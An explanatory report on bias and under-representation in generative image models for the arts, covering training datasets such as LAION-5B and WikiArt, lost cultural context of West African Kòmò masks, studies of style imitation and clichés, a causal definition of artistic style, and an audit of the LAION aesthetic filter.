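# Bias and Under-representation in Machine Learning for the Arts

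## How generative systems learn art, and what they can miss

A generative model is a computer system that learns patterns from examples and produces new images, sound or text. A text-to-image model, the best-known kind in the visual arts, makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The examples it learns from, called training data, are mostly images with captions, and most come from the open web. They include many works from some artistic traditions and very few from others. Researchers who work on bias in this field study how much this imbalance affects what the systems produce, and who is worse off as a result.

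Artists and curators raised the problem of under-representation early, and they objected to more than the number of artists included. Peh (2023) gathered several of their views for The Art Newspaper in *Is AI generating an ‘averaged’, one-sided, view of art history?* The Senegalese artist Linda Dounia Rebeiz pointed out that the Western canon, meaning the works and artists that museums, textbooks and markets treat as the most important, is also the most widely documented art. Mathew Dryhurst, who built a tool for searching training data with the artist Holly Herndon, thought that a prompt such as "a painting", which names no culture, gender or place, would most likely produce Western archetypes. Peh objected that the datasets treat images as data points and omit their historical and social context. These were informed opinions, not measurements, and testing them requires some knowledge of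 how the systems learn.

### From captioned pictures to new ones

The open models that researchers have studied most closely, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion series, use a method called diffusion. In training, a program converts a picture's caption into numbers and adds random noise to the picture. A network then estimates the noise using only the noisy picture and the caption. The program compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of rounds, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step, with a prompt guiding each step, until a picture remains. It has learned roughly which visual patterns go with which words. The network cannot learn a fact about an artwork from a training example if the fact appears in neither the pixels nor the caption.

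The system converts the captions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images. Similar items have embeddings that lie close together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, puts images and texts into one such space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image–caption pairs, moving each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP to encode prompts. Developers also use it to filter training images and score generated ones, so a word with a poor CLIP embedding can cause problems at several stages.

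Each training example adjusts the network slightly, so patterns that recur often influence it more than rare ones. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five image–text datasets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of the CLIP type and 24 image generators. Performance rose linearly as frequency rose exponentially, or score ≈ a + b × log(number of examples). Going from 100 examples of a concept to 1,000 therefore improves the score about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. Most concepts were rare. For CLIP, the trend held even when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. For the generators, the main measure was an aesthetic score, a model's prediction of how much people would like a picture. Human ratings followed the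 same trend, but people can like a picture that misrepresents an artistic tradition.

Image generators seem to need fairly few training images to imitate an artist's style recognisably. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) took two sets of 400 styles and generated 1,000 pictures in each style with versions of Stable Diffusion. The likeness to the originals jumped at between 112 and 241 training images, depending on the version and the set, whereas Van Gogh has about 213,000. Training new models for each count would have been a cleaner experiment but would have cost an estimated $10 million, so they compared different artists within existing models, which assumes that one artist's pictures are about as easy to learn as another's. A single art expert rated a sample of 20 styles, and the ratings agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases. The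 counts also depended heavily on the form of the name used. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa had 19 images under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa". A few hundred images can therefore be enough, provided that the captions name the artist, but work by an unnamed maker adds to no artist's count.

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports only a weak correlation between how often a class of object occurs and how accurately CLIP recognises it, with good results for some rare classes in a group made up largely of spiders, fungi and the like. This is compatible with the finding of Udandarao and colleagues, who averaged over concepts with similar counts, because an average hides the variation among those concepts. A low count is a reason to expect trouble with a tradition, but somebody still has to look at the pictures to check.

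### LAION-5B and WikiArt

Much of what outsiders know about the training data of image generators comes from LAION-5B, a dataset that a non-profit organisation made public in 2022. As described in *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took the images that had alternative text, the short description a page holds for screen readers or for when an image fails to load. They then used CLIP to measure how similar each image was to its text, and discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.28 for English or 0.26 for other languages. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion images.

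This left 5.85 billion pairs: 2.32 billion with English captions, 2.26 billion with captions in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion with captions whose language the software could not identify, often names of products and places. English captions make up only about 40% of the total, but Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 learned mainly from them. The training of 1.5 also drew on a smaller set selected by an aesthetic filter.

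Developers have since disclosed less about their training data. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) note in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that Stability AI described the training data for a 2024 model only as a "wide variety" of data, some of it synthetic and some public. Findings about LAION therefore apply directly to older models but only by inference to newer ones. This inference has some support, since Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies correlate strongly across web datasets built in quite different ways.

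Researchers who want pictures labelled by artist, style and genre often use WikiArt, an online art encyclopaedia that volunteers edit. The usual research copy has 81,444 works, which Taylor and colleagues credit to 129 artists, mostly active from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. The artists are mainly Western. According to Hugging Face's *wikiart* page, where many people download the copy, 129 is actually the number of artist labels, one of which is "Unknown Artist". *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* (2018) counted 1,119 artists in a download of almost exactly the same size, so the "unknown" label probably covers many painters whose names WikiArt does record. The live site is larger, with some 250,000 works by 3,000 artists, according to the description that CT State Library quotes.

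A few painters account for much of the collection. *Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Enhanced Visual Representation of Paintings* (2021) found that 23 artists made 17,785 of the about 76,000 paintings in its copy. The collection is mostly Western, with the sizeable exception of ukiyo-e, the Japanese tradition best known for its woodblock prints. *Color Through Time* (2026) removed ukiyo-e and sculpture to get a coherent corpus. That is a sensible decision for a history of colour in Western painting, but it also shows how a collection can become narrower each time somebody reuses it.

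### Gaps that come before the model

Before anyone trains a model, objects drop out at every stage that leads to the dataset. An object has to survive, a museum has to acquire it, someone has to photograph it and publish the photograph, and a caption has to describe it in a language that the dataset builders keep.

Gaps can begin with what museums collect. *A Dataset for Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction* (2026), which draws on descriptions from mainly Western museums, acknowledges that coins, weapons, tools and carved carts are largely absent because those museums did not class them as art. Translation into English then makes the remaining descriptions less precise, as when an "episode", which has a place in a story or a liturgy, becomes a "scene". Online coverage is also uneven. *Representation of Non-Western Cultural Knowledge on Wikipedia* (2021) compared 100 artists and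 100 artworks from the Western canon with matching sets of notable ones from elsewhere, and found many times more coverage of the Western sets on Wikipedia, its image library and its database. One explanation, published in The Signpost (2023), a newspaper about Wikipedia, is that the other traditions lack digital images and reliable sources in the appropriate language.

The language of a dataset's captions affects which countries it represents. According to *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), datasets with English captions over-represent the United States, Britain and Canada and under-represent African and South American countries, while Japan ranks first in datasets with Japanese captions. But how often captions mention a country does not show how often people appear in the images. Captions in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, mention China more than any other country, yet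 *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found a person in only 23% of those images. Filtering by quality can further reduce cultural coverage. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) reports that using CLIP scores to select the "top-quality" English pairs excludes the *yalı* (a Turkish waterside house) and the *kiji* (Japan's national bird). Developers had a motive to use such filters, since *No Filter* (2024) shows that English-only data raises scores on popular Western-oriented tests, even though it lowers cultural diversity. Training on worldwide data first and then on English data improved diversity without lowering those scores.

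### A mask on a museum website

The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York (the Met) owns a helmet mask from West Africa. Its photograph shows a domed wooden head with gaping jaws and attached horns, quills and a bird's skull. The record on the Met's *Kòmòkun or kònòkun (head of Kòmò or Kònò) helmet mask* page lists a maker ("Bamana or Senufo blacksmith"), a date range of more than a century, three possible countries, the materials and the measurements. Even basic fields like these can mislead. The Met classifies a similar mask, on its page *Kòmò Helmet Mask (Kòmòkun)*, under "Woodwork-Furniture", so a dataset built from that field would group the mask with furniture.

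The page also has a short essay explaining how the mask was made and used. Kòmò is an association whose members study plants, animals and spiritual energy. A blacksmith carves the mask's wooden base, and members add to it over time as their knowledge grows. Performers wear the masks with costumes of cotton and feathers at nightlong events with music, where they identify malevolent forces, track down criminals and offer people help with their problems. A LAION-type scraper would save the picture and its alternative text but not the essay. The short texts that accompany related masks on the same page give only the title, maker, materials and people. Other museums publish less. The Art Gallery of Hamilton's record for *Bamana Komo Mask* lists the artist as unidentified and gives the materials, size and donor, but doesn't describe how the mask was used.

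Some of the missing information was never meant for outsiders. The art historian Susan Elizabeth Gagliardi explains in the Met's *Arts of Power Associations in West Africa* that association leaders reveal carvers' names only to those who need to know, for fear that enemies will attack them. The label "unidentified" may therefore mean that a name was kept secret, though a reader would assume it had been lost. Most chapters also forbid women and children to see the masks in any context. According to the museum's text on the guide app Bloomberg Connects, many members say that those who do risk death.

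A caption reading "forbidden to women" would also be wrong. In *Seeing the unseeing audience* (2018), Gagliardi found that some women and girls in western Burkina Faso who were born under a chapter's protection may watch. Others listen from indoors or talk with the performers through a wall, so they experience the work mainly as sound.

Some communities now attach conditions to digital material through schemes such as Local Contexts' *Traditional Knowledge Labels*. One label, which Oregon Digital reproduces, marks material normally reserved for men and includes a request that outsiders not copy or remix it without permission. Such labels appear on the page around the image, so a pipeline that keeps only the image and its alternative text loses them. Contextual knowledge includes these conditions, as well as who made a work, when, from what, for what use and with what meaning. In *Cultural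 Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) criticize tests of visual question answering for often stopping at naming the object. A system could pass such a test by identifying a mask, even if it could not describe the occasion the mask was made for.

### Representative of what?

Critics use several terms for what goes wrong, each with a different meaning. Under-representation means that a group, tradition or medium has a smaller share of the data or the output than of some stated reference. The initial pool of artworks for *ArtECulture* (2026), a test of how models interpret emotion in art, had 1,132 non-Western works out of 4,928. A stereotype is a fixed, widely recognised image that replaces a group's real variety. A generator would produce one if it answered every request for Japanese art with Mount Fuji. Flattening reduces a culture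 to a narrow set of features, which need not be famous. A model might give every Kòmò mask the same horns and smooth wood, and few users would recognise them as a cliché. Erasure leaves a people or tradition out, or simplifies it past recognition, as would happen if the prompt "kòmòkun" produced a generic carved face. Counting images can reveal under-representation but not flattening, which could persist in a dataset with a million West African masks.

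A count of images is useful only when compared with a stated reference. The *ArtECulture* pool, which was 77% Western before its makers added to it, is heavily skewed relative to world population. It may or may not be skewed relative to all surviving works of art, because nobody has a total. Using the canon as the reference can favour a smaller dataset. *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* describes a set of 1,485 images by 60 artists as a better representation of important Western art than WikiArt, which is some fifty times larger but lacks certain major works and leans towards the 20th century. Communities may also want fewer images, and some Kòmò chapters may want no photographs at all. Harvard's Peabody Museum, an anthropology museum, restricts particular pictures at the request of community representatives, according to its *Collections Access Considerations*.

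### The argument in four steps

*HanMoVLM* (2026), a work on judging Chinese painting by machine, puts the common view in a sentence: training on Western-centred web data leads to "artistic blindness" towards non-Western art. It offers this as background and not as a result of its own, and the sentence runs several claims together. Taken apart, they are these:

1. The record of art that models learn from is uneven.
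2. Models learn that record without the context of the works in it.
3. Their outputs carry the unevenness over, or enlarge it.
4. Identifiable communities lose by this.

The uneven record is the best documented of these, at least for the datasets that outsiders can inspect. When a generator learns from pictures and brief captions, the loss of context follows almost directly from its training. The loss is less certain for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, because their training may include essays like the one on the Met's page.

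A generative model can reproduce an imbalance in its training data or amplify it, and each finding needs its own evidence. If 77% of the training pictures are Western, a model that produces 77% Western pictures from neutral prompts has reproduced the imbalance, while one that produces 95% has amplified it. Showing either requires counts of both the training pictures and the outputs, but secrecy about training data often makes the first count impossible.

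Loss is the hardest to establish because it requires identifying a particular community and a particular harm. A larger share of the data does not always remedy that harm, and Taylor and colleagues caution that greater inclusion in training data risks making the harms of these systems worse. Painters who object to imitation, for example, may be content to have fewer than a hundred images in the dataset.

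## Imitating Van Gogh, ukiyo-e and Renaissance portraits

Before text-to-image models reached a wide public in 2022, much machine-made art came from style transfer, which made a user's photograph look like a Van Gogh or a Japanese print. In *Biases in Generative Art*, Srinivasan and Uchino (2021) examined ten cases of style imitation and asked what an art historian would find wrong with each. The systems date from 2017 to 2020 and are long out of date. The question of what information a program would need in order to learn an artist's style, which Srinivasan and Uchino answered with an equation, has stayed more relevant.

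### Ten cases from six systems

CycleGAN, a method from 2017, is trained on two sets of pictures, such as landscape photographs and Van Gogh's paintings, with no photograph matched to a painting. One network turns photographs into imitation paintings. A second learns to distinguish the imitations from real paintings, and the first is adjusted until the second mistakes its output for real paintings fairly often. Another network converts each imitation back into a photograph, and training penalises any difference from the original, which roughly preserves the scene. Srinivasan and Uchino chose an example in which the photograph shows a field with red flowers. The "Van Gogh" version has no red flowers and looks like a field in a dry season. Yet Van Gogh painted red flowers in a green field in *Green Ears of Wheat* (1888), and in his letters he praised red and green as colours that "cause each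 other to shine brilliantly".

ArtGAN, also from 2017, generates pictures from a label such as an artist, a genre or a style. Its developers took the yellowish tint of some output as a sign that it had learned ukiyo-e. Srinivasan and Uchino reply that woodblock prints naturally have a yellowish tint (some of it may come from the paper ageing). The output lacks the features they consider characteristic of ukiyo-e: exaggerated foreshortening, asymmetrical design, areas of flat colour and imaginative cropping of figures. They call this a framing effect, because the developers defined "style" as something their model happened to reproduce. The developers also said that ArtGAN had recognised Gustave Doré's preference for dull colours. But it had learned mostly from his engravings, which are grey because of the medium. Doré also made paintings, such as *Little Red Riding Hood*, that are not grey.

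Two of the systems misrepresented the people in the pictures. AIportraits, an app that drew attention in 2019, redrew a user's photograph as a Renaissance portrait. The app was trained on about 45,000 Renaissance portraits, mostly of white sitters, and it lightened the skin of people of colour, among them the actress Tessa Thompson. The company Abacus.AI offered an online tool that changed the gender of a face. When Srinivasan and Uchino gave it portraits of young men by Raphael and Piero di Cosimo, it returned men with beards, because it had classified the sitters as women. The sitters had long hair, which was common among young men at the time.

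In other cases, style transfer changed colour and surface but hardly touched the drawing. The website DeepArt redid Fernand Léger's Cubist *Propellers* in the manner of a Futurist war picture by Gino Severini, but the propellers stayed still, although Futurism was about movement. It also redid a portrait by Mary Cassatt after one by the Expressionist Ernst Ludwig Kirchner. The colours changed, but the face kept its shape, without the sharp chin or pointed nose of Kirchner's portrait. CycleGAN's versions of Cézanne likewise lack his geometric patterns.

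### An artist's style as a cause

A program that learns what pictures labelled "Doré" look like has learned a correlation, which mixes Doré's own habits with the properties of engraving. Srinivasan and Uchino propose to define style as a causal effect instead, using methods that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Let X be the artist and Z the artwork. In their view the genre g, the art movement a and the material m influence both. A common cause of this kind is called a confounder, and one has to adjust for it to find the effect of the artist alone:

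P(Z | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Z | x, g, a, m) × P(g, a, m), summed over all g, a and m

The notation do(X = x) means setting the artist to x while keeping the overall mix of genre, movement and material, rather than the mix typical of x. In practice, one works out how x's pictures look within each combination of genre, movement and material, then averages over the combinations, weighting each by how common it is overall.

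To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a collection includes 100 pictures by Doré. Genre and movement are fixed, and the only variable is whether a picture is in colour.

| Material | Share of Doré's pictures | Share of whole collection | Chance that a Doré in this material is in colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engraving | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| Painting | 10% | 80% | 0.8 |

Among the pictures labelled "Doré", the chance of colour is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. With the formula, it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The difference, 0.56, is the confounding bias. A program that learns from the label alone would treat Doré as an artist who rarely used colour, although by the formula he was a colourful artist who made many engravings.

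Selection bias arises when a picture's chance of entering the data depends on what is being studied. Leaving out Doré's ten paintings removes the figure of 0.8 from the data, and reweighting cannot recover it. Srinivasan and Uchino identify this bias in ArtGAN's Doré and in AIportraits, whose data lacked pictures of darker-skinned sitters.

Transportability bias arises when someone applies an effect found in one population to another where it doesn't hold. Reweighting can correct for some differences between populations. If the new collection is half engravings and half paintings, reweighting gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. But if the new collection consists of photographs, whose colours depend on the camera and the light, the 0.8 doesn't apply because it came from the way Doré painted. Srinivasan and Uchino classify the failed Cézannes and the motionless propellers as transportability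 bias. They also include the long-haired men, since a sign of gender that works for one period can mislead in another.

### Problems with the formula

The formula requires a value for every combination of genre, movement and material, but many combinations never occurred. Van Gogh made no Byzantine mosaics, so the probability that one of his Byzantine mosaics would be in colour is undefined. Srinivasan and Uchino say the sum should cover only the movements, materials and genres in which the artist worked. That removes the mosaics, but somebody then has to choose new weights. If the weights are the artist's own proportions, the sum equals the plain correlation (0.08 in the Doré example), so the adjustment has no effect.

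The direction of cause is, I think, a harder problem than the missing combinations.

Srinivasan and Uchino state that the adjustment is valid only if the artist does not influence the things one adjusts for. But artists choose their materials. If Doré engraved because he liked working in line, engraving is part of his style, and adjusting for it removes some of what one wanted to measure. The right answer would then be 0.08 rather than 0.64. The choice between the two figures depends on which way one draws the arrow between artist and material, and one cannot tell from the data which is correct. Srinivasan and Uchino accept that experts would draw different graphs, and regard this as a way to test for bias under different assumptions.

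They also consider the artist's emotions, which nobody can observe and which influence both artist and artwork in one of their graphs. Because this common cause is hidden, no amount of data on genre, movement and material can identify the artist's effect on the artwork. They conclude that nobody can accurately model the true style of any artist. This conclusion seems too strong, because the same argument would apply to a skilled human forger, and forgers have fooled museums. An imitator needs to know how the artist would have painted a given subject, which is a different and perhaps easier question than what caused the paintings.

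Srinivasan and Uchino also did not test their causal explanation. They did not retrain CycleGAN with movement and material as extra inputs to see whether the red flowers came back. The flowers may have disappeared for a simpler reason, such as few of the training paintings having any. Several of the findings rest on one or two images.

One of the most serious charges has the weakest evidence. The photo app GoART tinted the woman's face red in its "Expressionist" version of *Black Matriarch*, a painting by the Black folk artist Clementine Hunter. Srinivasan and Uchino compared this with the app's version of a white Renaissance sculpture by Desiderio da Settignano, whose face turned much less red. They saw similar results with the app's Byzantine style, which tinted the woman's face blue. But the two works differ in medium, period and background as well as in the colour of the face. A filter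 that tints dark areas more strongly could produce this result, and it would still work badly for dark-skinned sitters. Showing this would require many portraits that differ in little except skin tone. The explanation for AIportraits is more convincing because the error is what one would expect from the make-up of its training data, though a comparison with a balanced training set would have strengthened it.

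### Measuring a style

Later measurements support Srinivasan and Uchino's point that material matters. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) compared 1,645 works by 89 artists using CSD, a network that turns a picture into an embedding meant to capture its style. Two works by the same artist had an average similarity of 0.496 if they shared a technique and 0.366 if they did not. The network partly separated Doré's engravings from his paintings, as if they were by different artists. His works were less similar to one another (a median of 0.263) than to Goya's (0.330).

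This is a problem for anyone who wants to score imitations automatically. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CSD, suggested that a score below 0.5 means an artist's style is absent and one above 0.8 means it is present. Frochte tested a weaker requirement, that an artist's works should resemble each other more than they resemble any other artist's. Of the 89 artists, 20 failed. The two worst cases were the Japanese painters Kawanabe Kyōsai and Hasegawa Tōhaku, whose works came out closer to those of the printmaker Sharaku. Velázquez, Delacroix and Klimt also failed, so the problem is not limited to non-Western art. Because there were only 10 to 27 works per artist, sampling error could explain all but three of the 20 failures.

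The failures carry over to generated pictures. Frochte had four image generators imitate eight artists. The score ranked the intended artist first in 88 of 95 pictures for the four artists who passed the check, but in only 1 of 92 for the four who failed it. A low score for an artist like Kyōsai may reflect the scoring method more than the generator. CLIP is not an obvious substitute. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues, 2025), its best version ranked the correct style first for only 45.7% of the works taken from the National Gallery of Art in Washington.

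Human annotators can look for particular clichés instead. For *Beyond Starry Night*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 1,000 neutral scene descriptions with Van Gogh's name and another 1,000 with the name of the Chinese ink painter Qi Baishi. Three volunteers examined each picture, and a cliché counted if at least two saw it. About 55% of the Van Gogh pictures had the swirling sky of *The Starry Night*, 52% had a saturated blue and yellow palette whatever the scene, and 17% had cypresses that the prompt didn't mention. About 45% of the Qi Baishi pictures had generic ink-painting backgrounds of mountains, pines and mist. In about 12%, generic Chinese decorative illustration replaced his ink-wash technique altogether.

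Srinivasan and Uchino complained in 2021 that programs reduce Van Gogh to the brushstrokes of *The Starry Night*, and these counts quantify the problem. The Van Gogh pictures reduce a painter to his most famous work, which is a stereotype in the sense used here. Some of the Qi Baishi pictures replace the painter's own style with a general idea of Chinese art, which is closer to erasure. Xing and colleagues had some interest in finding such clichés because they had built a system to avoid them, but the majority rule among annotators is a reasonable safeguard.

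The four audited models are not the strongest available. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated the general quality of image generators from 1 to 10. They gave OpenAI's GPT Image 2 a 9.10, and gave 2.70 and 5.45 to two versions of Qwen Image, which belongs to the same family as one of the audited models. Better general quality does not seem to have solved the problem, though. When Xing and colleagues asked for particular periods of Van Gogh's career, GPT Image 2 still tended to use the same swirling strokes and blue-yellow palette for all of them.

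The annotators' counts are better evidence than Xing and colleagues' automatic measure, which is the distance between generated pictures and real paintings from the requested period. On that measure, all six generators tested on their own came closest to the Saint-Rémy period, when Van Gogh painted *The Starry Night*, and were furthest from the Paris period, which seems to match the counts. GPT Image 2's distances were 69.27 for Saint-Rémy and 84.20 for Paris. However, the system that Xing and colleagues designed to avoid clichés shows the same order, so some of the difference may come from the reference paintings.

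### What viewers and artists noticed

Viewers may accept a picture as a genuine painting even if it gets the style wrong. In *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles*, Asperti, George and colleagues (2025) tested both how accurately models imitate styles and whether viewers take the results for human work. They used AI-Pastiche, a collection of 953 pictures that twelve models made from 73 prompts, covering five centuries of mostly European painting. About 600 people each judged whether a human or a machine had made each of 20 images, a random mix of these pictures and real works from the National Gallery of Art. They took about 28% of the machine-made pictures for human work and about 20% of the human works for machine-made.

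Viewers accepted 40% of the Cubist imitations and 38% of the Impressionist ones, but only 24% of the Renaissance and 21% of the Baroque. Naïve art came last at 16%. It uses flat space and disregards correct proportions, whereas the models kept adding depth and haze at the horizon. When the researchers asked for a flatter picture, the result was merely oversimplified. Art Nouveau came first at 47%, but this was due to a single prompt for a pencil sketch of a seated man.

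Asperti and colleagues identify excessive sharpness and realism as the main fault. Portraits in a Baroque or Romantic style had skin detailed down to the pores, and still lifes had a photographic gloss. These newer models often rendered the scene convincingly but failed to reproduce the painter's surface, which CycleGAN had copied at the expense of the scene. They also made historical errors, such as a van in a Bruegel-style winter landscape and sneakers on a girl washing clothes in the 19th century. One model painted the Baptism of Christ with the wound in his side that he received at the crucifixion, apparently because it had combined images from different points in his life.

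The 28% figure probably overstates the models' ability, because the researchers picked the best pictures from a larger pool. It also doesn't measure whether a picture was in the requested style. A convincing Cubist painting would count as a success even if the prompt had asked for a Renaissance one. This may be why the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better (33%) than DALL·E 3 (30%), while a separate survey on how well the models followed the prompt ranked them quite differently. European participants outnumbered others by about six to one, and the comparison paintings came from one American museum, so the study can't show how well the models imitate non-European traditions or how people from those traditions would judge the results. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have less trouble with sharpness.

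Living artists can say whether an imitation of their work misses something that other viewers would not notice. In *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) asked twelve artists from five European countries for three works each and had ChatGPT make two pastiches of every work. The artists rated the pastiches on a scale of 1 to 10, with an average of 3.58 for how far they recognised their own style and 4.83 for artistic value.

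The artists' comments are more informative than the grades. The Romanian artist Ion Grigorescu deliberately left his painting *Măriuca* looking unfinished. ChatGPT finished it, and he thought only the bed cover was in the right spirit. The British artist Tom Chamberlain builds up drawings by making marks, erasing them and drawing them again until the surface looks almost weightless. The pastiches showed the look of such a surface without the process, and he wrote that they "make me want more hand, more touch". Both artists found something lacking that a photograph of the work does not explain. For Grigorescu it was why the painting looks unfinished, and for Chamberlain it was how the surface was made. This fits the complaint that generators learn art without contextual knowledge.

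Dinu and colleagues also compared originals and pastiches with five vision models. The average distance was 0.063 for texture and colour, 0.463 for fine visual detail and 0.674 for a broader perceptual measure. They infer a "compositional gap", meaning that ChatGPT copies texture well but fails to reproduce composition. But their prompt had told ChatGPT to use a "different composition and concept", so they had partly asked for a difference in composition. The five models also use different scales, and the comparison lacks a baseline distance between unrelated works. The artists' judgements are stronger evidence, though the artists knew a machine had made the pastiches and had no human pastiches to judge alongside them. Some of the originals were sculptures and installations, for which ChatGPT had only photographs.

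### Whose names work, and whose names users type

Some models hardly respond to artists' names. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) tested whether the artist named in a prompt can be identified from the resulting picture. They tried Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev but left both out of the main experiment because the names often had "little to no effect", even in short prompts. Each model produced nearly the same photorealistic picture with or without the name. Su and colleagues suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, and add that describing the style in words might still work. They show example pictures but give no rate, so it is unclear how many artists are affected. The finding need not conflict with the clichés that Xing and colleagues counted, because those came from later models and involved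 two very famous painters.

Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could imitate the Polish illustrator Greg Rutkowski and the Chinese artist Ruan Jia, while version 2.1 could not. They later learned of a report that the training data for 2.1 had excluded Rutkowski's work. Version 2.1 also used a different text encoder, which could have weakened the link between names and styles even if no work had been removed. Whatever the cause, artists who object to imitation may welcome the result, but a little-known tradition that drops out in the same way may no longer be represented in the system at all.

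Users' requests are also imbalanced. In *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024) analysed about 2.6 million prompts from Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and listed the ten most requested artists in each of three datasets from 2022 and 2023. Men hold 27 of the 30 places. Artists based in Europe or North America hold 26 and artists based in Japan or China hold the other four, leaving none for artists based in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. More than 99% of the prompts were in English, which limits what these lists can show about demand elsewhere.

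Users learn which words produce good pictures and repeat them, so the lists reflect this habit as well as taste. Early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended "trending on artstation", which refers to a website where commercial artists show their work. The phrase was among the most common in 2022 but had left the top ten by late 2023. Requests for artists also became less concentrated. Rutkowski accounted for 9.58% of the Stable Diffusion prompts that named anyone in 2022, while the film director Wes Anderson led the Midjourney list in 2023 with 0.51%.

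Neither Van Gogh nor any ukiyo-e artist appears in any of the three lists. Researchers have good reasons to test dead painters, whose works are out of copyright and easy to find. But nine of the ten artists Stable Diffusion users named most often in 2022 were alive, and most of them were illustrators or concept artists who could lose commissions to an imitation.

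## The aesthetic filter that selected training images

An artist's name works in a prompt only if the model was trained on pictures by that artist, and before training, developers discard most of the pictures they collect. One tool for choosing which to keep is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small program that estimates how much people would like an image. Christoph Schuhmann, the German schoolteacher who founded LAION, released it in 2022. Taylor and colleagues later ran it on about 330,000 images of art and reconstructed how Schuhmann had made it. They conclude that it favours realistic pictures, Western and Japanese art, and images of women, and that developers who filter with it may pass those preferences on to their models.

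### From an embedding to a score

The predictor works on a picture's CLIP embedding and not on the picture itself. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the scores approximate people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The network has several layers, but because they are all linear, they reduce to one weighted sum like this. The same direction in CLIP's space therefore counts as "better" whether the image shows a mask, a teapot or a sunset. Anything CLIP doesn't encode has no effect on the score.

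In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) scored the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B that have English captions and published those that met a series of thresholds: 1.2 billion images at 4.5 or more, 600 million at 5, 12 million at 6 and 625,000 at 6.5. A threshold of 5 keeps about one image in four, and a threshold of 6.5 keeps about one in 3,800. LAION wrote of an earlier version of the filter that images below the threshold were useful for training CLIP models but of limited use for training generators.

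The team behind Stable Diffusion trained its first version on images with an aesthetic score of 5 or more. Taylor and colleagues mostly use a cutoff of 6.5, because researchers often treat images above that score as high-quality. Their counts at 6.5 therefore describe a much narrower selection than Stable Diffusion's training images.

Developers disclose so little about their data that it is hard to know how much the predictor matters today, but some still use it. The model in *Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pre-Trained MLLMs* (2025) was trained partly on LAION-5B images that scored above 5, and *BlendFusion* (2026), a method for generating synthetic training images, includes the score as an optional filter. NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Filter*, part of a toolkit for preparing training data, uses the same kind of predictor. The museum platform museum-digital lets people sort its objects by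 the score, so the score can also affect which works visitors see first.

Other developers have rejected the filter. In the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), Baidu's team compared the filter's scores with trained annotators' judgements of 1,000 images and found a rank correlation of only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order. The team built its own scorer, as did the *WeLM-Image* (2026) team. A replacement has its own aesthetic biases, and outsiders can't audit it unless the company releases it.

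### Captions that mention people

Taylor and colleagues' first audit concerns the captions in Schuhmann's subsets. They searched for words that name groups of people and asked whether images with those words were more likely than others to reach 6.5. Their measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [ P(term and top) / (P(term) × P(top)) ]

"Top" means a score of 6.5 or more, and the comparison group is the 1.2 billion images scoring at least 4.5. The fraction is the pass rate of images whose captions contain the term, divided by the pass rate of all images. PMI is 0 if images with the term pass at the average rate, positive if they pass more often, and negative if they pass less often. The average pass rate is about 0.052%, so if a million captions mention a group, about 520 of their images would pass at that rate. If twice as many passed, the PMI would be log 2. Taylor and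 colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, so the sign and ranking are easier to interpret than the size.

Because PMI is a ratio, terms with equal values can have very different numbers of selected images. If two terms both pass the filter at exactly the average rate, each has a PMI of 0. But if 18.5 million captions contain the first term and 50,000 contain the second, 9,617 images pass for the first and only 26 for the second. The smaller count could easily be 20 or 31 by chance. That count is also well below the 112 images at which Verma and colleagues first saw a generator begin to imitate a style, so a group can have a neutral PMI and still be nearly absent from the selected data.

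Captions mentioning women had a positive PMI, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people had a negative one. Images with captions naming Hindus, Buddhists or Christians passed more often than those naming Jews or Muslims. Terms for Asian and African communities scored higher than terms for European or Caucasian ones, which seems at odds with the claim of a Western bias. Taylor and colleagues suggest that captions seldom mention whiteness because people treat it as the norm, so the few that do are unrepresentative.

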